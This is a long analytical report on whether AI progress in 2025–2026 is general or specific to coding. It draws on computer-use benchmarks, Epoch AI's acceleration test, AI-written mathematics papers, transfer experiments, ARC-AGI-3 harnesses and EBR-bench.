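The estimated horizon doubled four times in about 16 months, almost exactly the predicted rate. This agreement is less impressive because it depends on the assumed slope. If the slope were twice as steep, the same scores would represent only two doublings, or one every eight months. The last estimate is also far above the length of a typical task.

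Raw scores on OSWorld rose more slowly than Epoch AI expected. In 2025 it forecast that the benchmark would be close to saturated, with scores above 85%, by the end of that year. The best official result in December 2025 was 72.6%, from a system that made ten attempts at each task. The first result above 85% came in July 2026, about seven months late.

Harder tasks allow a better check, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 new ones with a median human time of 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to submit an expense claim by following a policy document, matching receipts to bank records and finding staff details in an old report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the agent should do. Each task has 27 checkpoints on average and receives two scores. The partial score counts the checkpoints the agent met, while full completion requires all of them.

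The best model the developers tested, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. If every task took the median 1.6 hours, that completion rate would imply a time horizon of about 20 minutes. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which implies a horizon of 17 minutes. The two estimates agree well, although typical task lengths on the two benchmarks differ by a factor of nearly 40 even after METR's correction for failed human attempts. Time horizons are based on finished tasks, so it would be wrong to treat the partial score as a success rate, which would give a horizon of two hours.

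Newer models have higher scores on both measures. The following figures come from Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, and Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's own results.

| Model | Tested by | Partial score | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's developers | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's developers | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
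| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, its developer | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its developer | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Only part of the rise is due to better models. The benchmark's developers changed the tasks and grading in August 2026, and Anthropic made further changes for its own tests. Opus 5's completion rate was eight percentage points higher in Anthropic's test than in the one run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark. Steel.dev lists a score for GPT-6 Astra on only a subset of the tasks (72.6%).

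Snorkel AI's result for Opus 5 implies a computer-use horizon of about 39 minutes, compared with the 32 minutes that METR's trend predicted for July 2026, when the model came out. Computer use has therefore kept roughly to the trend, but it has not clearly caught up with software. In spring 2026, METR measured a software horizon of at least 16 hours for an early Claude Mythos Preview. That is at least 48 times the 20 minutes estimated for Opus 4.8 on computer use, about the same gap as a year earlier.

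Task length does not fully explain the difficulty, however. *OSWorld 2.0* found that only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for agents, while 44% were hard. For example, people easily close a pop-up window that drifts across the screen, but an agent takes a screenshot, decides where to click, and misses because the window has moved. The paper concludes that trends from software apply only partly to computer use.

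The kinds of mistakes computer-use agents make have also changed. In a sample of failures on the original OSWorld, more than 75% involved clicks in the wrong place. On the new benchmark, agents can usually operate the programs but forget instructions, overlook messages that arrive during the task, or guess instead of asking the user. Coding agents on SWE-CoWork had similar trouble when they had to gather requirements from colleagues. Better vision and mouse control may have solved the problem specific to computer use and exposed a weakness that also limits coding agents.

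The rise in computer-use scores is moderate evidence against the view that the gains are limited to coding. Scores in the OSWorld-Verified table more than doubled, although the models had no separate means of running code. Some agents use programming as a shortcut on other tests. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, direct calls to programs, or files.

Developers also train models directly for computer use, so the rise doesn't show that coding skill carried over to it. In April 2026, Holo3, a relatively small model specialised for computer use, scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified, ahead of the 72.1% that Anthropic's general-purpose Sonnet 4.6 had reached the month before. Specialised training can evidently produce a high score on short tasks without a leading general model, as the separate-training reading predicts. The checkable-task reading also fits, since programs do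 most of the scoring on both benchmarks.

### A statistical test for acceleration

Similar growth rates in several fields do not show whether progress sped up, or whether it did so in every field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this on four measures: the general ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a newer version of the machine-learning benchmark.

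The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning a constant rate of progress. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. A third was a line that could bend once. The other five steepened gradually, and the most extreme of them rose towards infinity at a fixed date.

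A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely than a straight line, even if its extra bends only follow chance variation. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve, including those for the ECI, by how well it predicted models it had not yet been fitted to.

1. Fit all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024.
2. Use each curve to predict the scores of later models, and measure the error over the next six months.
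3. Add the next model to the data, fit the curves again and repeat.
4. Compare the average errors of the eight curves.

Epoch AI also repeated the test with the data prepared in four ways. One version included only models that set a new record. Another filled in values for the days between records, so that a company wouldn't seem to progress faster just because it released models more often. Epoch AI then left out one model, or a short stretch of dates, at a time to see whether a different curve would fit best.

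For the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, the two separate lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On METR's horizon, that speedup would shorten an eight-month doubling time to between 2.7 and 4 months. Several of the gradually steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

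The faster trend began with reasoning models in 2024, before the coding agents of late 2025 appeared. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time as models began to reason at length, so Epoch AI cannot say which change caused the faster trend.

The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the ECI includes many coding and mathematics benchmarks and so overlaps with the other two. Epoch AI warns that the evidence for acceleration comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where developers have made a particular effort and programs can check the answers. AI progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

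On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. This fits poorly with the software-only and checkable-task readings, under which progress should be faster on WeirdML because it consists of programming problems that a program scores. Epoch AI suggests the setup may explain the result. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. That explanation would fit the separate-training reading.

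But the test could easily have missed an acceleration on WeirdML, because Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. If five record-setting models were spread evenly over that year, and their scores typically fell three points above or below the trend, the standard error of the estimated slope would be 3.8 points a year. With a true rate of 7 points a year, a margin of two standard errors would run from slightly below zero to almost 15, so even a doubling to 14 might not show up. A test based on prediction also tends to favour a single line when data are scarce, because there are too few models to estimate a second line well. The WeirdML result is therefore only slight evidence for separate training.

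### Mathematics from contest problems to research

Mathematics has changed about as dramatically as programming. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers with the answers, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A well-known website listed the problems as "open" because the mathematician who runs it had not known of those papers.

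Within a few months, companies were reporting new mathematical results. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In August its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems, so the benchmark can no longer measure much further progress.

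On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 sets of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's top subscription service.

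Nobody yet knows how many of the results are correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main ones come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often it succeeds or on what kinds of problem.

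The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after finding a wrong sign in an argument that two other papers relied on, and it revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one of those had a proof checked in Lean.

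Even with these doubts, mathematics is strong evidence against the software-only reading, under which progress in mathematics would not have changed pace. Some of the skill could come directly from coding, since writing a proof in Lean is a form of programming. But more than half of the main results had no Lean proof, and the contest problems in METR's study required only an answer.

The other three readings fit the rise. Any general improvement would include mathematics, a program can check a numerical answer or a Lean proof, and developers also invest in the field. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and several AI mathematics start-ups.

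Research mathematics could distinguish between these readings better than contest problems can, because only part of it is easy to check. Choosing a question worth answering and writing a proof that others can learn from both take judgement. Even correctness can be hard to judge without Lean. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge in February 2026, and acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

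Complaints about the October manuscripts match this division. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and would have thrown it away as a journal editor. The checkable-task reading gains support if models have improved much more at finding correct proofs than at explaining them. So far that support is weak, because it rests on the reactions of a few readers, and not all of them were negative. Infobae reports that another mathematician, Hector Pasten, found better citation of other authors in the papers he looked at.

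## Experiments on whether training on code improves other skills

AI improved at coding and mathematics over the same period, but training on one may have done little to improve the other. Researchers have studied this by training small, openly available models on one kind of problem and testing them on others. Karpathy's explanation of the coding gains gives a reason to expect little transfer.

### The argument from checking

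Karpathy (2026) says in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while language models automate what people can verify. (An AI wrote the summary from one of his talks, and he read it over before posting it.) He argues that models improve faster at coding and mathematics because they cannot practise creative or strategic work in the same way. For that work, they depend on imitating human text or on skills that happen to carry over from their practice, and he considers neither reliable. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier version of this argument.

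The argument depends on training on code doing little to improve other skills. If it helped them a lot, models would also get better at writing and giving advice, and it would matter much less that no program can grade writing or advice.

In the 2026 talk, Karpathy adds that a jump in ability depends on more than easy checking. His rough formula multiplies four factors: how easily results can be verified, how much attention developers gave the task in training, how much data covers it, and how much the task is worth economically. So a task that is easy to check but that no developer cares about would improve little. He suspects that GPT-4 got better at chess partly because its training data included more chess. The formula moves his argument closer to the separate-training reading.

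In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei similarly predicts that AI will soon solve any solvable problem that is easy enough to check. He also points out that a system can solve an open scientific problem without learning anything general, since nobody needs its method to work on a second problem. AI's recent mathematical discoveries are therefore weak evidence of transfer.

One reply to Karpathy is that models, as well as programs, can grade answers. A model can compare an answer with a reference answer or score it against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used a small model to judge whether answers to science questions meant the same as the reference answers. This grader was noisier than a program, which is partly why they kept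 only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, compared with 18,100 of about 32,000 programming problems.

A business plan has no reference answer, so its grader would need good judgement. In 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for every field, but The Decoder reported in April 2026 that nothing concrete had come of the rumours. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, verification might prove harder than training the models.

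A task may also look impossible to check only because models are still bad at it. The forum post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models from a three-year period could reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade. If this is common, some of today's judgement tasks will become checkable as models improve.

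The other main reply is that general habits learned from coding, such as planning and checking, may carry over to other work.

### From code to mathematics

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) tested one of these habits, checking. They gave a small model (1.7 billion weights) between two and 16 attempted solutions to a problem and rewarded it for picking a correct one. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on code, then tested both on choosing among eight solutions to each problem from three mathematics contests.

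The copy trained on code picked a correct solution 4.7 percentage points more often than the untrained model, averaged over the three mathematics contests. Training on mathematics raised the average by 13.9 points, so practice at checking code produced roughly a third of that gain. This fraction is imprecise because each contest has only 30 problems and the results varied by several points between runs. On programming problems, training on mathematics added 1.7 points, nearly as much as the 2.1 points added by training on code.

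The researchers suggest that code is harder to learn from because unit tests pass some faulty programs and fail some correct ones. Training on code may therefore improve other skills less partly because the model learns less from it.

Code also came last when researchers compared three kinds of training. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), they trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on games, mathematics or code. They tested every copy on the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry and logic games.

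| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04% | – |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% | 2.94 points |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% | 6.25 points |
| 100 games | 63.48% | 7.44 points |

The comparison favours games, because each of the 100 games can produce endless new situations, while the other two copies trained repeatedly on the same 100 problems. The code copy also learned more slowly than the mathematics copy. Games and mathematics are only about a point apart, and each field had only one training run, so another run might reverse their order.

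Gains on Reasoning Gym also did not extend to harder tests. The copy trained on games scored 78.4% on contest mathematics, compared with 78.6% before training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small gain on Reasoning Gym from training on code is therefore little reason to expect gains in long professional tasks.

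### Skills and answer formats

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on about 12,000 programming problems. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the instruct version had also learned from examples of how to follow instructions. The table shows both versions' scores before and after training on code.

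| Test | Base version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 56.4% → 50.8% | 69.0% → 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 10.0% → 6.7% | 13.3% → 16.7% |
| CountDown (reaching a target number by arithmetic) | 1.1% → 0.0% | 24.4% → 22.6% |
| Knights and Knaves (working out who is lying) | 17.9% → 13.9% | 10.1% → 17.6% |
| Zebra (logic-grid puzzles) | 0.3% → 31.2% | 31.5% → 32.1% |

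The base version got worse on four of the five tests, and the instruct version got better on four. Li and colleagues conclude that training on code helps the instruct version on other skills but may hold back the base version. On average, though, the base version gained more, 3.4 points compared with 2.5 for the instruct version. All of the base version's gain came from the Zebra puzzles. Some of the other changes are tiny, such as the contest results, where each version's score changed by one problem out of 30.

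The base version could probably already solve some of the logic puzzles but did not give its answers in the required form, so it probably did not learn to solve them from programming. Its new Zebra score is almost the same as the instruct version's score before training, and training on mathematics also raised the base version's score from almost nothing to about 21%. On other tests, however, Li and colleagues read the answers and found that the model trained on code stuck to the rigid style of its training examples, and the grader often could not find the answer.

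A score therefore depends on both the chance that the grader can read an answer and the chance that a readable answer is right. Suppose a model gives 90% of its answers in a readable form and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. After training on code, it reasons better and gets 65% of its readable answers right, but only 75% of its answers are readable, so its score falls to 49%.

Changes in format would also explain some puzzling results. After one kind of mathematics training, the base version's score rose from 70% to 82% on one test of short programs, HumanEval, but fell from 65% to 39% on another, MBPP. A change in programming skill is unlikely to have moved the two scores in opposite directions. The tests differ in format, however, because MBPP questions come after three worked examples and HumanEval questions come with none.

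### From code to medicine and law

Medical and legal questions are further from programming than mathematics is, so they are a better test of general transfer. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 openly available models that had been through reinforcement learning with the models they started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and a third group of questions on medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields.

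These averages depend heavily on three of the 18 models, which each lost more than 20 points outside their own fields. Without those three, the average change outside the models' fields would be a gain of 1.3 points. But the median change was a loss of about 2.5 points and only six models improved, so the typical model still showed no transfer. Eight of the 18 got worse in the fields they had trained on, which suggests that some of the training was poor.

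The pattern was clearer when Hu and colleagues grouped the results by field. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points on code and 15.4 on mathematics. On average, the models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 points on the medical, legal, financial and table questions.

The models in this comparison came from different developers and differed in many ways besides their training field, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of one model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems from a different field. The copy trained on code got better at code and significantly worse at the medical, legal and similar questions. Training on mathematics improved code more consistently than training on code improved mathematics. The copy trained on general knowledge questions got better at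 mathematics but worse at the medical and legal questions, the kind closest to its training.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. A program or a proof follows definite logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing loosely connected or conflicting statements. That difference would limit how much training on code helps with other work. But the researchers tested only a few starting models, and training one of them, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics raised scores in other fields by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain. They count this as the same result because mathematics scores rose about five points more than scores elsewhere, much the same gap as with the 1.5-billion-weight model. This gap shows that training helped most in its own field, which is compatible with some transfer to others.

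Answer formatting may also have distorted these results. One of the three large declines came from Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial questions, whose score on the medical test PubMedQA fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The questions on that test ask for yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score about a third. Because the score was far below that even before training, the grader was probably failing to read most of the answers, and the drop is very weak evidence of a change in medical knowledge.

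A program can mark the medical and legal tests as easily as a mathematics contest. If training on code did not improve scores on them, being easy to check was not enough for a skill to improve, and a developer would have to train for these tests separately, which favours the separate-training reading. None of these experiments tested essays or business advice, so they do not show how much training on code helps with judgement tasks.

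### New skills and existing ones

Cheng and colleagues offer another explanation for the uneven transfer. For each of six fields, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 models with seven and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems. The fields were mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and "simulation", which mostly means predicting what a program will output without running it. Training on other fields raised scores in mathematics, code and science, but scores in logic, tables and simulation didn't rise much unless the model had trained on the same kind of problem. Even training on code did little to improve simulation scores.

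Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Qwen models were trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science at that stage, so almost any later practice may bring out abilities they already have. Logic-grid puzzles were rarer, so a model has to learn to solve them from practice on the puzzles themselves. This would also explain why practice on knowledge questions improved mathematics in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Neither group varied the pretraining, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

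Repeated attempts give some idea of whether training added a skill or brought one out. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the 2% to 30%, the benchmark score rises sharply, but the model could already solve the problem. If the untrained model still fails after very many attempts and the trained one succeeds, training has probably added a new ability.

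Cheng and colleagues made this comparison after training on all six fields together. On contest mathematics, the smaller untrained model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. On logic-grid puzzles, training let models of both sizes solve puzzles that the untrained models did not solve. The test is only a rough guide, because the larger trained model stayed ahead of its untrained version on mathematics too, and the results depended on how randomly the models chose their words.

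A more serious problem is that gains in mathematics after training on code may have nothing to do with learning to program. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the training rewards were random or the models practised on a single example. To measure the transfer of coding skill, researchers would need to train a control copy on the same programming problems with random rewards, then compare its mathematics scores with those of a copy trained with proper rewards. This control is especially important because most of the experiments described here used Qwen models.

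The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics of mixed difficulty and another mainly on hard mathematics. The second copy scored higher on the AIME 2024 contest (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on simple programming (73.1% versus 82.3%). In general, training in other fields raised scores much more on easy mathematics and code tests than on hard ones. If this is also true of leading models, transfer would help least with the difficult tasks on which they improved most in 2026.

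### From small models to leading ones

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and the evidence on how size affects transfer is contradictory. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the field they were trained on, without a matching gain elsewhere. But in their data, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder's scores outside code changed by +2.6 points at 3 billion parameters, −23.3 at 7 billion and +24.3 at 14 billion. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern of transfer at 7 and 32 billion.

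Leading models have also seen more pretraining data of every kind. If Cheng and colleagues are right, training on code can bring out more existing skills in these models, and transfer should be broader than in small models. But developers have already put their leading models through extensive reinforcement learning, so much of this easy improvement may have happened before the coding gains of late 2025.

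The small models were also trained differently from coding agents. They were trained on programming problems that they answered in a single response, while coding agents work through many steps, which might build more general skills. The games in *GlyphBench* are closer to the work of coding agents because the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Training on these games transferred better than training on code, but that could also be because the games were more varied.

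The experiments give moderate evidence that training small models on code helps them a little with mathematics and puzzles and hardly at all with medical or legal questions. They give only weak evidence that the progress of leading models is neither general nor limited to software.

### What developers pay to train

AI companies' spending on training environments offers indirect evidence about leading models. Each environment combines practice tasks, the tools to attempt them, and an automatic grader. Karpathy says that the companies build more environments for economically valuable work such as coding, and that they probably left out many other checkable tasks because those are worth less. He advises founders to look for valuable, checkable fields that the companies have neglected and build environments for them.

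A market in environments for separate industries is consistent with the separate-training reading, but also with substantial, incomplete transfer. If practice in coding made a model equally good at accounting, nobody would need to pay for an accounting environment. If it helped only partly, developers would still buy one. In the experiment on checking solutions by Toshniwal and colleagues, training on code produced a third of the gain that training on mathematics did, so a developer who wanted better mathematics would still have paid for mathematics problems. Cheng and colleagues also found that a model trained on all six fields at once did about as well in each as a model trained on that field alone, so adding another environment may do little harm to other skills.

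The purchases are therefore good evidence against complete transfer but only slight evidence for separate training. A more informative test would measure how much a new accounting environment improves a model that has just become much better at coding. If the coding gains carried over, the model should start out better at accounting than its predecessor did.

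## Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench

Newly invented games can help show whether the gains come from general progress or from separate training in each domain, but only if developers have not trained their models on something similar.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, had this problem with its first two puzzle sets, even though it kept the official test puzzles private so that models could not memorise them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third set, explains why that was not enough. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, little in the private set is new to the model.

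ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is a record of reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers. The model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC's colour scheme does, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the scheme. The model had evidently seen ARC data, but it could have learned the colours from puzzles published on the web, so the record is only weak evidence that it practised on millions of imitations.

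### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of short computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and on each turn presses a key, selects a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing moves between turns. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out what the moves do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

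The designers allowed only basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with intentions. They banned letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go". They also checked that the games differed. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. The set has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

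Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. This is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person does not solve them all, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

The score for a level depends on how many moves the model needed:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²,

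where a is the model's number of moves and h is the median among people who completed the level. Thinking costs nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the human number on level 1, takes twice as many moves on levels 2 and 3, and never completes level 4. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ¼)/15, or 15%, despite finishing three of the five levels. A model that completed only the first level of each game, in about 3.7 times the human number of moves, would score 0.5%.

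That was roughly the level of the best models at release. In the paper's April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model, though there was time to test only one reasoning setting. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% in a different harness.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

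OpenAI had objected to the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 pictures, fewer than the roughly 50 moves a person needs to finish one late level in a public game.

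OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, a step called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup for official scores so that comparisons between companies are fair.

ARC Prize ran both kinds of test on Astra. In its Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features. The table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

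| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra could work out nearly every game, even without extended reasoning. The Standard harness also tests whether a model writes down what it needs before losing everything else. This may explain why Astra did better with private reasoning switched off than with low effort. Without private reasoning, a model has to think in its visible reply, which the harness can keep.

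Human testers kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize still thinks a future general AI should succeed in the Standard harness, which also allows comparisons between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, mixes the two harnesses. In the same harness, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

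The Provider Adapter also differs from harnesses designed for particular games. A team at Duke University built one such harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but the score stayed at 0% on BP35, which was also not one of the three. OpenAI's memory features contain no strategies for games, so they cannot have supplied the answers.

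In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. ARC Prize considers the result meaningful progress towards general ability but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format.

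### Code, practice or broader ability

Astra did not need to write programs to get these scores. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its official tests, although it cannot see whether a company runs tools behind its own interface. Astra did write notes that look like code, with coordinates, rules and ordered plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Programming practice may have taught it to describe situations this way, which would be transfer in the strict sense. But training on games could teach the same habit, and chess players use compact notation without knowing how to program.

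When ARC Prize tried a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model run code, Astra built software for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and for the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Coding can help as a tool, but it doesn't explain the official scores.

Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement, and The Decoder names targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. The games are easy to practise on because a program can score them and ARC Prize's engine was built to run at 1,000 frames a second. ARC Prize published three games in July 2025, eight months before the full release, so developers had time to build imitations. *GlyphBench* shows that training on large numbers of games is practical.

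Keeping games private protects against memorised solutions but not against practice on the format. Scores on the public games are even weaker evidence of general progress, so ARC Prize leaves them off its official leaderboard. Agno, a software vendor, reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% on the public games, and that a run of Gemini 3.7 Flash that started from GPT-5.6's work reached 96%.

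The speed of the rise is a reason for caution. In the ECI formula, a model's log-odds on a benchmark should rise by the benchmark's slope times the gain in capability. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% is a rise of 5.8 in log-odds. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score would have risen by about eight points in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra. ARC-AGI-3 would therefore need a slope of about 0.7 to fit the formula, more than three times the 0.21 of the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles.

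Part of this steepness arises because models must complete the levels in order. If a model had the same independent chance of solving each of five levels and always matched the human number of moves, the two scores would correspond to per-level chances of about 6.5% and 88%. The slope would still be about 0.56, so something more specific than the general trend probably improved, such as note-taking over long tasks or skill at this kind of game.

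The timing also fits poorly with the simplest version of the view that progress is general. Opus 4.6 was already a very strong coding agent when it scored 0.5%. The harness lowered its score, but even tripling it, as OpenAI's settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol, would have left it at 1.5%. Scores rose only after the benchmark had become a public target. Developers had had little opportunity to prepare their models before the March result, and nobody outside the companies knows whether that was still true in September.

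### A board game with room to practise

Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench on 1 July in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). The benchmark uses Earthborne Rangers, an existing card-based game about exploring a wilderness, which few people play and which involves little spatial reasoning. The test covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours and contain 21 possible objectives. The model gets the rules, a card database and a map, and it can keep notes. It plays 10 or 30 times, but at launch only the last fifth of the games counted, so it could use the earlier ones to experiment.

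Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 hardly improved over 30 games and stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. They were bad at avoiding fatigue, the game's form of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck. The in-game day ends when the deck runs out. A day lasts about 24/(1 + f) rounds, where 24 is the deck size and f is the fatigue per round.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
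|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models also tried few different decks, even though the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. Opus 4.8 tried only a fourth or fifth as many as the older Opus 4.1. In informal tests, letting models run code or play through Claude Code or Codex made no significant difference. A guide by an experienced player added just 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed one later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on, which supports the separate-training reading.

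Astra's results weakened that conclusion about two months later. According to the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's developers, Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card but had not discovered its full potential. The best player in Epoch AI's human study had also found the trick.

Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models now do better on average than the median person and occasionally match the best person. Only 13 people finished, and all came from the developers' personal and professional networks.

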